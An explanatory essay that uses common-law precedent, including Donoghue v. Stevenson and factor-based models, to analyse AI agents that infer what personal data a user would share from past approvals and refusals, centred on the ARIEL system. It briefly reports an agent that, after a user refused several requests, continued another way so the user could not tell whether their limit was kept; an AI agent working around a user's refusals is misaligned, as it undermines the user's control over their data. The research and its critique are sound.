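# Legal Precedent as a Model for Agents That Infer What a User Would Disclose from Past Decisions

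## How courts decide from earlier cases, and what a disclosure agent does

A precedent is an earlier decision that a court gives weight to when it decides a later case. Reasoning from precedent is typical of common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where much of the law of contracts, trusts and negligence came from judges' rulings rather than statutes. Some personal AI agents now work in a similar way. These agents carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a table or ordering groceries, and can send the user's data to other people and companies as they do so. When someone asks for a piece of that data, the agent can look up what the user allowed or refused before and use those decisions to settle the new request. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when this kind of inference works, and much of what they found is specific enough to test on an agent.

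### Precedent in the courts

Most court cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree about what happened, and the judge decides whom to believe. Precedents come from cases in which the parties dispute the law itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides the judgment in such a case into five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling that answers the question, and the result, meaning who won.

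Later judges care most about the ruling, or ratio (in full, *ratio decidendi*), which is the ground on which the court decided the case. Later courts must follow or distinguish it. Other remarks in the judgment, such as how a slightly different case ought to go, are *obiter dicta* and are not binding. Judges rarely mark which sentences state the ratio, so a later court has to work it out from the whole judgment. Even where the first court put its rule into a single sentence, that exact wording is not binding.

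The doctrine that courts must follow earlier decisions is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "standing by things decided". Common-law systems have a strong version of it, under which a court must follow a binding precedent even when it thinks the earlier court got the law wrong. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. Most appeal courts must also follow their own decisions, though they can sometimes overrule them. Overruling a decision means ending its force because it was wrong, and an appeal court usually needs to find the decision plainly wrong first. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one.

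A lower court can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who paid nothing for trust property must return it if the trustee gave it away in breach of the trust. A later recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new ruling must keep every element of the old one and add to it, and must still produce the old result on the old facts. A court that faces a binding precedent must therefore follow it or distinguish it, even if it disagrees with it.

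All of this applies only if the new case falls within the old ratio. If it falls outside, the old case may still serve as an analogy, close or remote, which a judge weighs along with everything else and may reject. Lawyers call this weaker kind of authority "persuasive", and it includes the decisions of foreign courts.

### The snail in the ginger beer

A single dispute over a drink involves nearly all of these moves. In August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a dark, opaque bottle at a café in Paisley, Scotland. Donoghue had already drunk some when, by her account, the friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. She had no contract with Stevenson, so the legal question was whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a consumer without one.

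In 1929, a Scottish appeal court had ruled against the consumer on almost the same question, in a case about a mouse in a ginger beer bottle. It now followed that ruling and dismissed Donoghue's claim. Lord Ormidale, one of its judges, had deferred to precedent in the mouse case, writing that he would have been inclined to find a duty if a consistent line of English decisions had not pointed the other way.

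Donoghue appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and three of the five judges found for her in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). The mouse ruling came from a lower court and did not bind them. They disapproved the ground on which two of the Scottish judges had decided it, which in substance overruled it. They had to treat the older English cases more carefully. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a driver was thrown from his seat when his mail coach broke down, and he lost his claim against the man who had contracted with the Postmaster-General to keep the coach in repair. The two dissenting judges thought this case decided the matter against Donoghue. Lord Atkin, in the majority, distinguished it because the driver had relied only on a duty arising from the repair contract, to which he was not a party, while Donoghue relied on a duty of care that existed apart from any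 contract. American courts, whose decisions did not bind the House of Lords, had already held the manufacturer liable in a case about a mouse in a bottle. Lord Atkin was glad to test his reasoning against the American decisions, but Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, gave them no authority.

Lord Atkin's opinion also contains a broad statement of the law and a much narrower one. The broad statement, which became famous, is that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone whom their conduct affects so closely and directly that they ought to have that person in mind. The narrower one, which he asked his colleagues to affirm, covers a manufacturer who sells products in a form meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way, and who knows that careless preparation will cause injury. He warned against stating the law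 more widely than a case requires, and wrote that "the actual decision alone should carry authority". Even so, the facts do not settle how widely the decision applies, because what made Donoghue ill can be described as a bottle of ginger beer, a drink, or an article for human use.

The judges had to assume that Donoghue's allegations were true and say what would follow in law. No court ever established that there was a snail. The trial of the facts was due in January 1933, but Stevenson died in 1932 and, according to Scottish Archives for Schools, the claim was settled. The precedent is therefore a ruling that the manufacturer owes a duty if the facts are as described. A stored privacy decision has roughly the same form, since it is a yes or no to a disclosure that someone has described.

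### What the agent has to decide

A restaurant may ask an agent that is booking a table for the user's phone number to complete the reservation. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the agent can allow the disclosure, refuse it, or pass the request to the user (escalation). The design assumes that another part of the system has checked who is asking, or at least that nobody has worded the request to manipulate the agent, which is a large assumption for software that deals with strangers all day.

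An agent that asked the user about every disclosure would make no disclosure mistakes of its own, but it would be of little use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, compare agents with phone apps, which ask for a few things such as location. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for one task, and often neither it nor the user can know which ones until the task is under way. People who face constant prompts tire of them and disengage, so the prompts no longer give them much control.

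An agent that decides some requests on its own needs a standard for doing so. Much of the earlier work with language models used general privacy norms, which are a society's views about which disclosures are acceptable. The theory behind this work is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* as a benchmark for privacy in response to public surveillance. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy or personal control. Information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting, which differ between a hospital, a shop and a family.

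To judge a flow one has to describe it, and Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, shows how with a mortgage application. The applicant signs a waiver, and the bank obtains a credit report from a credit bureau. The applicant is the data subject, the bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The information type is whatever a credit report contains. The last element is the transmission principle, the terms on which the information moves, in this case "with the subject's signed waiver". Flemings and colleagues turn these into the five fields of a request:

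- data type: what the agent would send
- data subject: whom the data is about
- sender: who would send it
- recipient: who would get it
- purpose or condition: why, or on what terms, the sender would share it

Newer designs keep the scheme. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), for example, makes an agent label each planned disclosure along these lines before it acts.

None of the fields can substitute for another. Even if blood test results are labelled "sensitive", an agent can't decide whether to share them without knowing who would receive them and why. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of AI companies' policies on referring users' conversations to the authorities, argues that changing even one field creates a different flow, whose justification has to be examined again. This makes it hard for an agent to rely on past decisions, because almost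 any new request will differ from the old ones in some field. To reuse an old answer, the agent needs a reason to think that the change makes no difference or only strengthens the case for the same answer. The law of precedent supplies such reasons and shows when there are none.

### Why the user's own decisions

General norms are a poor standard for a personal agent, partly because there are too few of them. Nissenbaum observes that explicit norms are likely to cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life, with much more coverage in a court or a stock exchange than in a beauty parlour. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may operate across many contexts at once, so designers may struggle to identify the relevant norms in advance. Researchers still disagree about whether this means contextual integrity should be revised.

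The other problem is that people differ in what they are comfortable with. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 60 situations in which someone shares information in violation of privacy norms, and wrote nine versions of each disclosure, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identified. They then asked 169 people which versions they would be comfortable with. Participants accepted about half of all versions. The vague and anonymous ones may not violate any norm, but participants accepted even the most detailed and identified version 29 percent of the time. Some participants answered as the recipient of the information, so not every yes was permission to share one's own data. Still, an agent that enforced the norm would have overridden many people.

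Flemings and colleagues measured the difference using a survey in which people judged disclosures by smart-home assistants. They tested how well the language model GPT-5 identified the requests that each person found acceptable. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the model's approvals that were right with the share of the person's approvals that it found, on a scale up to 100. Using only its own knowledge of general norms, GPT-5 scored 27.1. The score rose to 58.4 with a list of norms drawn from the survey, and to 79.0 with sixty of the person's earlier answers. For requests that people rejected, it rose from 78.3 with general norms alone to 90.6 with the earlier answers. General norms were thus much worse at predicting what people would share than what they would withhold.

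Other people's views can still help predict what a user would disclose. Wu and colleagues found that their participants often agreed with one another, enough for a model to base its predictions partly on the decisions of similar users. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the data from that study, emphasizes variation instead. Few requests got the same verdict from everyone, and people approved sharing a type of data, such as location, with one app but not with another. These findings are compatible, and in practice designers combine the user's own decisions with other people's views. The system of Flemings and colleagues starts from the user's decisions and uses general norms for comparisons that those decisions don't settle.

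The record is the stored list of past requests, each with the user's yes or no. It can start empty. *EgoVeil* (2026), a system for first-person video, starts each user with an empty memory, asks about selected cases, and predicts later choices from the user's confirmations.

### A record of four decisions

Suppose a user has decided four requests so far. In all of them, the user is the data subject and the agent is the sender, so only the other three fields vary.

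| | Data type | Recipient | Purpose | User's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone number | restaurant | confirm a booking | yes |
| 2 | full home address | grocery service | deliver an order | yes |
| 3 | phone number | restaurant | marketing | no |
| 4 | blood test results | the user's own doctor | treatment | yes |

The parts of precedent reasoning have these counterparts in an agent that works from such a record:

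- Case law: the record.
- The facts of a new case: the five fields of the new request.
- The ratio: the user's reason for a yes or a no, which the agent has to guess, since the record holds only the answer.
- Following a precedent: giving a new request the old answer, most securely when the new request is at least as strong a case for that answer (the *a fortiori* rule).
- Distinguishing: not reusing an old answer, because a field has changed in a way that matters to the user.
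- Persuasive analogy: a prediction from requests that merely resemble the new one.
- Overruling: the user's change of mind about an earlier answer.
- The higher court: the user, who decides whatever the agent escalates.
- *Stare decisis*: no obvious counterpart, since people do not normally treat their own past choices as binding.

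## What a recorded approval shows about what the user wanted

A past decision can guide a later one without binding anybody, because it can be good evidence of the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theoretical authority. The strength of the evidence depends on circumstances such as who decided, who argued the case, and how much evidence and time they had. A user who taps "allow" knows their own wishes better than anyone else does, but has probably heard no argument against sharing and may have looked at the prompt for only a second or two.

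In *Towards Context Adaptive Privacy Decisions in Ubiquitous Computing* (2012), Schaub, Könings and colleagues proposed an agent that reuses stored privacy decisions. They conceded that the system can only approximate a user's true preferences, because those exist only in the user's mind. How accurate the approximation is depends on what the agent stores and how carefully people answer.

### A judgment and a log entry

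In the design of Flemings and colleagues, a log entry might record that the user agreed to give a restaurant a phone number for a booking. The entry has the result and a few of the facts that a judgment would contain, but it lacks the legal question, the reasoning and the ruling. The user's decision was also never argued or appealed.

A judgment usually includes many more facts than the ones that decide the case, so a later judge can rely on a detail that nobody stressed at the time. The five fields leave out whatever the designer did not think of. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) gave 36 people phones that logged each time an app accessed protected data, and later showed them screenshots of some of those moments. Participants would have blocked 29 percent of requests from apps they could see on the screen and 43 percent from apps running out of sight. None of the five fields records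 whether an app is visible, so an agent would see people giving different answers to what looked like the same request.

An answer means little without the legal question it addresses. Similarly, the user may have been asked, in effect, "can the restaurant have your number for tonight?", while the agent stored the approval as an answer to "can restaurants have your number?"

The reasoning helps a later court decide how broadly a ruling applies, which the facts alone could not settle in the snail case. When a user approves giving a restaurant their phone number, the log entry is the same whether they think phone numbers are harmless or saw no other way to get a table. The first user would probably give the number to a shop as well, but the second might not.

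Refusals are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit they had tried to set. A list of refused actions doesn't state that limit, as a legal ruling would have.

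A judge also hears from both sides, and a later court can see which objections the first court considered and rejected. A permission prompt, by contrast, normally comes from the software that needs the permission. If nobody mentioned that the restaurant might use the number for marketing, the user's approval doesn't show whether they would accept that use. But the log entry would look the same if the user had thought about marketing and had not minded.

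Finally, the losing party in court has a reason to appeal, so a judgment that has stood for years has survived some scrutiny. But a user who taps the wrong button may never find out, and a permission left in place is weak evidence that the user still wants it. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues point out in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy* that people typically do not go back into their phone's settings to withdraw a permission. The first answer therefore stays in force whether or not the user still agrees with it.

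### How the prompt shapes the answer

The wording of a prompt affects the answer. On iPhones, developers can add their own text to a permission request, and earlier research cited in *Android Permissions Remystified* found that users were significantly more likely to grant requests that included such text. The text may tell people something they need to know, or it may just sound reassuring, and the log would look the same either way. As a precaution, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action in its prompts without recommending approval.

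What a user approves also depends on the options offered. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents Conleash, a system in which an approval carries over only within stated limits. In a study of 16 people who use AI agents, each person did three tasks with Conleash and three with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow. They granted limited permissions of this kind in 46.3 percent of decisions with Conleash and 13.3 percent with the usual buttons. An agent that saw only the two logs might wrongly infer that they came from two groups of people with different attitudes.

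A record of approvals also depends on which requests reach the user. Android ordinarily prompts the user when an open app does not yet have the permission it needs. In an earlier study, people granted 86 percent of these requests. Mendes and colleagues gave 93 people phones that asked about every access, including background access, unless the person had answered the same question in the last half hour. These people granted 66 percent of the 65,261 requests they answered. Some of the difference may arise because most of them were students and many had a technical background, but the researchers attribute it to the kinds of request each method captures. If they are right, a record built from ordinary prompts overstates how willing people are to share.

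### Prompts that people stop reading

Users who tire of constant prompts may answer them without paying attention. Researchers call this habituation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as the company says, so the figure alone does not prove that anyone was inattentive.

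Stronger evidence comes from a test in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to the website Hyrax, which reports Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so people can be selective when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic was arguing for having an automated classifier review commands instead, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

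These numbers allow a rough estimate of how strongly an approval indicates that a command is harmless. Suppose that people approve 97 percent of harmless commands. The testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, so an approval is only 0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one. After 50 prompts the ratio drops to about 1.02, so an approval is almost no evidence that the command is harmless. A refusal is stronger evidence, because it is 0.136 / 0.03 ≈ 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one, and still about 1.7 times as likely late in a session. The exact ratios are unreliable, because the 97 percent comes from ordinary users rather than the testers, and running a command is different from disclosing data. But they suggest that an agent should give a recorded refusal more weight than a recorded approval.

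The broadest approvals may also be the least considered. Of the 16 people who tried Conleash, only 3 had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 had said they use "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is small, but the finding is a problem for an agent that works from precedent, because "Always Allow" looks like the clearest instruction in the log.

Even attentive users may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, for example because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to share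 a "customer profile" could be just as uninformative.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. An agent may therefore mistake a tired user's run of approvals for a firm preference.

### Caring about privacy and sharing anyway

Many people say they value their privacy and then hand over personal data. Researchers call this the privacy paradox and disagree about whether it is a real inconsistency. If it is, some recorded approvals went against the values of the people who gave them.

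Some of the phone research seems to support this. The 36 participants in *Android Permissions Remystified* filled in two standard questionnaires about privacy concerns. The correlation between their scores and the number of requests they wanted to block was 0.16, which was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

The rival view is that people weigh risks against benefits each time, so they can have a general concern and still approve a particular request. Someone who dislikes being tracked by advertisers can still want a restaurant to have their number. The reasons the phone users gave fit this view fairly well. They thought 71 percent of the requests they would allow were necessary for the app's core function, and 53 percent of those they would block were unrelated to the app's purpose.

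A general attitude can also affect some decisions and not others. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, analysed the answers of the 169 people whose judgments make up the *CIDER* dataset. A person's need for privacy, measured by questionnaire, had no significant effect on how many disclosures they accepted overall, which would look like a paradox on its own. But it did affect whether they accepted disclosures that fully identified someone. When the messages were about other people, participants with a fairly low need for privacy accepted an estimated 25.4 percent of these disclosures, compared with 15.1 percent for those with a fairly high need. Acceptance of anonymous messages was almost the same in both groups.

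Users can weigh risks against benefits only if they know what data the app is getting. When the phone users wanted to allow a request, they correctly picked the data involved from five options only 44 percent of the time. Some of their approvals were probably mistakes by their own standards and others sensible trade-offs, but a log that records only yes or no doesn't show which were which.

### One answer for every later use

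Android 6 introduced a system called ask-on-first-use, which treats a user's first answer as a precedent. The phone asks the user the first time an app requests a type of data, such as location, and applies the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data. In legal terms, the system always follows the first decision and never distinguishes a later request from it. Later versions of Android softened this, for instance by letting users grant a permission for one time only.

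Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often people's first answer matched what they wanted later. For about a month, 131 people answered prompts on their phones, up to once a day, about whether they would have allowed an access that had just taken place. For the median participant, ask-on-first-use, which applies the first answer to later requests, would have been right 84.6 percent of the time.

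That figure combines two groups of users with very different results. About half of the participants, whom the researchers called Defaulters, allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answers were right 93.3 percent of the time. The rest, called Contextuals, varied their answers with the circumstances, and their first answers were right only 64.5 percent of the time.

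The researchers then built a model that used context, including whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often the user had refused similar requests. The model started from other people's decisions, and after 12 answers from a new user, its median accuracy was 96.8 percent. For Contextuals, it made 43 percent fewer errors than ask-on-first-use but was still wrong about one time in five.

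In that study, participants' answers had no effect on the phone. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) reports a one-week study of 37 people in which refusals took effect. An app refused microphone access, for example, received a recording of whale song instead. Participants refused 24 percent of requests, compared with 60 percent in the earlier study. People may be less likely to refuse when an app might stop working, though the two studies also covered different types of data.

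Ask-on-first-use was no more accurate when refusals took effect. It was wrong 20 percent of the time for the median participant, and two thirds of its errors released data that the person wanted to withhold. About 64 percent of participants went against their first answer at least once. The context-aware model was right 90 percent of the time on the phone, and 95 percent when the researchers later ran a version of it on a computer.

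The interviews at the end of the study suggest one reason for the errors. Nearly a third of participants did not know that an answer carried forward to the app's later requests. One expected a permission to be "for just that one use". The phone stored these participants' answers about a single moment as general rules.

More prompting did not solve the problem either. Mendes and colleagues calculated that Android 9, which still applied the first yes to later requests, would have released data against their participants' wishes 15 percent of the time. Even that error rate would have required the median participant to answer 64 prompts in a week.

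### Sharing by hand and sharing through an agent

Much of the data an agent could learn from comes from surveys, or from times when users shared something themselves. The phone studies offer mild support for using surveys. Ask-on-first-use had a similar error rate whether the answers were hypothetical or enforced, even though people refused far more often when the answers were hypothetical. Survey answers may therefore show fairly well how consistent people are, but less well how much they would share. GPT-5's scores in the previous section come from predicting survey answers, so the same doubt applies to them.

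Guo and colleagues tested whether people accept the same disclosures when an AI agent does the sharing. They randomly assigned participants to judge messages sent either by a person or automatically by that person's AI assistant. Overall, delegation made no significant difference to how much people accepted, but it made them less tolerant of identifying details. When people judged messages they would send about themselves, acceptance of two of the three fully identified versions was about 24 percentage points lower if an AI assistant would send them.

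Some differences went the other way. Recipients were about 15 points more willing to accept detailed but anonymous messages about somebody else when an AI assistant sent them. An agent that learns from what a user shared by hand therefore can't correct for these differences just by being slightly stricter about everything. The scenarios were hypothetical and all involved breaches of privacy norms, so the effects might be much larger or smaller when an agent gives a restaurant the user's phone number.

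The same study shows that one decision may reveal little about another. A person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64 percent of the time. Answers from two different people judging the same scenario, in the same role, matched 59 percent of the time. Since participants accepted about half of all versions, even unrelated answers would match roughly half the time. Guo and colleagues advise against letting an AI system decide what to disclose based solely on what the user has shared before, and suggest asking people again when the terms of the delegation change.

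### What noisy answers can still predict

An agent can infer what a user wants even if some answers in the record are wrong. Suppose a user's taps match the user's wishes 80 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent. Then the majority of five taps on the same kind of request is right 94 percent of the time. The phone models similarly used each person's average refusal rate for a given kind of request. An agent that learns from taps is therefore much more reliable with several decisions than with one, even though common-law courts can rely on a single precedent.

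Collecting more approvals corrects for random mistakes but not for habit, because habitual approvals are all wrong in the same direction. If a tired user approves 95 percent of the requests they don't want, a hundred approvals will only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. Testing the agent on the user's next decisions would not expose the problem, since those come from the same habit and the agent would predict them very well. The Defaulters were the easiest people to predict, but someone who approves everything may have decided to do so or may have stopped reading. Wijesekera and colleagues saw a related problem in their own method. Extra prompts made the model more accurate but risked habituating people, which would make their answers less reliable.

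The *CIDER* data give some idea of how much past answers help when people are paying attention, since the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Guo and colleagues asked language models to predict which versions of a disclosure a person would accept. GPT-5.4 was right 61.9 percent of the time with no information about the person, 65.9 percent with the person's yes and no answers from six earlier scenarios, and 72.5 percent when it also had full descriptions of those scenarios and messages. Most of the improvement came from the descriptions, which is a good reason for an agent to store more of the situation than five short fields.

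## Following a past decision when the new request is at least as strong

Even a stored answer that reflects what the user wanted helps an agent very little unless the agent can apply it to requests the user has never seen. The most cautious way to do this is the *a fortiori* rule (Latin for "with stronger reason"), which applies a past outcome to any new case that is at least as strong for that outcome. For example, someone who gave a grocery service their full address should not mind if it asks for just the postcode.

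The rule needs only the facts and outcome of the old case, so it suits a privacy log. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains that under this rule the wording of the earlier court's reasons matters only as a guide to which facts were material.

### The rule with factors

Researchers in AI and law often state the rule in terms of factors, which are facts that count for one side. Much of this work builds on HYPO and CATO, two programs that generated arguments about the misuse of trade secrets. One factor for the plaintiff is that the defendant got the secret by deceit, and one for the defendant is that people could work out the secret by taking the product apart.

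A past decision settles a new case if the new case has every factor for the winning side that the old one had, and no factor against that side that the old one lacked. If X stands for the factors of the old case and Y for those of the new one, the rule requires:

X_for ⊆ Y_for and Y_against ⊆ X_against

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The rule in this section is the result model of precedent. The philosopher John Horty set out the model in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) and had earlier defended it against objections from the legal theorist Larry Alexander.

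*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives the example of a plaintiff who won even though people could take the product apart and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. The only factor in the plaintiff's favour was that it had taken security measures. If a new case has all of these factors and the defendant also used deceit, the earlier decision requires that the plaintiff win.

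The rule does not settle a case in which the defendant used deceit but the plaintiff took no security measures, because one of the factors that favored the plaintiff in the past case is missing. Many people would think the deceit matters more, but the rule does not involve weighing one factor against another.

A single new factor favoring the opposite outcome also stops the rule from applying. In Mullins's example, a court lets an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage but posed a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog. The same two factors are present, but the dog is an assistance animal, so under the result model the court is free to rule against the airline.

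Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* proves that the rule can be checked by listing the differences that count against repeating the old outcome. If the list is empty, the new case must have the same outcome. The list leaves out differences that only strengthen the case for that outcome. If every past case has at least one difference on its list, a court may decide either way, whereas an agent can ask the user.

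### The rule with ordered values

The fields of a data request are hard to classify as factors, because a field such as a phone number is not in itself a reason for or against sharing. Prakken notes a similar difficulty in law, where it is often hard to say which side a particular value favours. But applying the rule only requires knowing which side a change in the value favours.

Prakken uses the example of a person who moves abroad for a time and may have changed their tax domicile. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad each favour the conclusion that it changed. Suppose a court found a change when the stay was 30 months and the share was 60 percent. That decision also settles a case with 36 months and 70 percent. It does not settle one with 24 months and 75 percent, because the stay is shorter, even though the share is higher.

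In general, let x_i be the value of field i in the old case and y_i its value in the new one. The old outcome carries over if:

y_i ≥ x_i for every field i

Here ≥ means "at least as favourable to the old outcome", so the ordering for a past yes is the reverse of the ordering for a past no. The new request can differ from the old one in any number of fields, as long as none is less favourable to the old outcome. Factors are the special case in which each field has only two values, present and absent.

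In Prakken's version, the orderings can also leave two values unranked relative to each other. If the old case has one of these values and the new case has the other, the old decision does not settle the new case.

The same rule can apply to any software that gives yes-or-no answers. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues) describes work that treats a machine-learning system's training data as a body of legal cases. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) turns the rule into a condition on classifiers called two-way monotonicity. If a classifier that meets this condition gives one case a certain answer, it must give the same answer to every case that is at least as strong for that answer.

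A language model that simply reads a list of the user's past answers offers no such guarantee. Flemings and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reasoned in roughly this way without instructions, by finding an old request that matched the new one in all fields but one. However, it tended to treat the two values in that field as equivalent. In one case, it inferred that a user who shared contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates.

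### How ARIEL applies a stored answer

Flemings and colleagues proposed ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic) in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. The system uses a language model to compare values and fixed rules to make the final inference. "Entailment" here means that a past answer implies the same answer to a new request.

Before any request arrives, the language model reads the user's past decisions and builds an ordering for each field. Each ordering is a numbered list of levels, and level 1 is always the easiest to accept:

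| Field | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | least sensitive | more sensitive |
| Sender | most authority to send the data | less authority |
| Recipient | most trusted, or most authority to receive the data | less trust or authority |
| Purpose or condition | relevant purpose, strong safeguards | less relevant purpose, weaker safeguards |

For one user, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted data types into six ordered levels. Public information was at level 1, contact information at level 4, sensitive personal and location information at level 5, and health data at level 6.

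ARIEL has no ordering for the data subject, because the data subject never changed in the surveys used to test it. If a restaurant asked for a friend's phone number instead of the user's, ARIEL could not rank the two people.

When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one field. For each of these, the language model assigns the old and new values of that field to levels. ARIEL then applies two rules:

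- A past yes carries over if the new value is at the same level or a lower one.
- A past no carries over if the new value is at the same level or a higher one.

Flemings and colleagues illustrate the first rule with a US Social Security number. The user has agreed to give a bank the full number to open a checking account, and the bank now asks for part of it for the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so the user's earlier agreement also covers the new request.

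Flemings and colleagues illustrate the second rule with a hospital's request for a user's number. The user has refused to give the hospital part of the number for an appointment, and the hospital now asks for the full number. The language model places the partial number at level 3 and the full number at level 4, so the refusal also applies to the full number.

Neither inference would work in reverse. A user who gives a bank the last few digits of a number may not be willing to give it the rest, and one who withholds the full number may be happy to give part of it.

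ARIEL counts the past yes and no answers that carry over and follows the majority. If the counts are equal, including when no past answer carries over, ARIEL escalates the request to the user.

### A postcode for the grocery service

In the second of the four recorded decisions, the user approved sending their full home address to a grocery service so it could deliver an order. The same service now asks for only the postcode, again to deliver an order. ARIEL ignores the other three decisions because they differ from this request in data type, recipient and purpose. The second differs only in data type. If the language model places a postcode at a lower level than a full address, the earlier approval also covers the postcode, and the agent sends it.

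If a user has given a service their full address, inferring that they would also give it their postcode is about as safe as such an inference can be, because the address contains the postcode and the service would learn nothing new. The same is true of the bank and the Social Security number. Most inferences of this kind are less safe. Neither a phone number nor an email address contains the other, so an agent that infers consent to share one from consent to share the other relies on somebody's judgment that the new item is no more sensitive.

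The reverse request shows why the levels must be fine enough. Suppose the user had approved sharing the postcode and the service then asked for the full address. The agent should escalate, and it will if the address is at a higher level. But in the six-level ordering above, both could count as location information, at level 5. ARIEL would then treat them as equal and release the address because the user had approved the postcode.

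The instructions to the language model only partly prevent this. They require separate levels for two values only if the user has refused one while allowing the other, so the model could still put other values on the same level.

How the agent describes a request can also change the outcome. A grocery service that asks for a postcode alone probably wants to check whether it delivers to the area. If the agent records that purpose instead of "deliver an order", the request differs from the old one in two fields, and ARIEL escalates it. Even wording could matter, since an agent that stored "phone number" in one entry and "mobile number" in another might count them as different values.

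Sometimes the user has allowed one disclosure and refused a similar one. The user let the restaurant have their phone number to confirm a booking but not for marketing. Suppose the restaurant now wants the number to send a reminder on the day. This request differs from the earlier two only in purpose. If the language model ranks a reminder as equal to a booking confirmation, the agent sends the number. If it ranks a reminder as equal to marketing, the agent refuses. If it ranks a reminder somewhere between the two, neither past decision settles the request, and the agent asks the user.

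### How close ARIEL is to the legal rule

Flemings and colleagues' test is in substance the same as the result model, though they present it as logical entailment and do not compare the two. Level 1 is the most favourable to sharing in every field, so a new request makes at least as strong a case for yes if its levels are all the same as or lower than the past request's, and at least as strong a case for no if they are all the same or higher. ARIEL's formal definition of entailment covers all the fields at once, as the legal rule for ordered values does.

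ARIEL compares a new request only with past requests that differ from it in at most one field, whereas the legal rule has no such limit. Suppose the grocery service asks for the postcode to deliver an order and promises to delete it afterwards. Compared with the old request, the data is less sensitive and the safeguard is stronger. Under the legal rule, the earlier yes decides the new request in favour of sharing, because both changes favour it, but ARIEL would escalate because two fields have changed.

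The limit greatly reduces the number of requests each answer settles. Suppose a request has four fields that can vary, each with six possible values, one at each level, which makes 1,296 possible requests. If the user has approved a request at level 3 in every field, the legal rule settles 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests, including the original. ARIEL's limit settles only 9, which are the original and the eight requests that lower a single field to level 1 or 2. The user will therefore have to answer more questions before the record covers much.

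Flemings and colleagues set the limit because requests that differ in several fields may belong to quite different contexts. Their example compares giving a full Social Security number to a bank to open an account with giving it to a tax official to file taxes. The recipient and the purpose both change, and they depend on each other. Opening an account is a good reason for a bank to want the number, but not for a tax official.

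That is a good reason for caution, but the limit does not fully deal with it, because changing one field can also pair a recipient with a purpose that doesn't fit. The user in the running example has sent blood test results to their doctor for treatment, and may well trust their partner more than their doctor. If the recipient ordering puts the partner at a lower level, the earlier yes carries over to a request to send the results to the partner "for treatment", which changes only the recipient but gives a purpose that doesn't apply to the partner.

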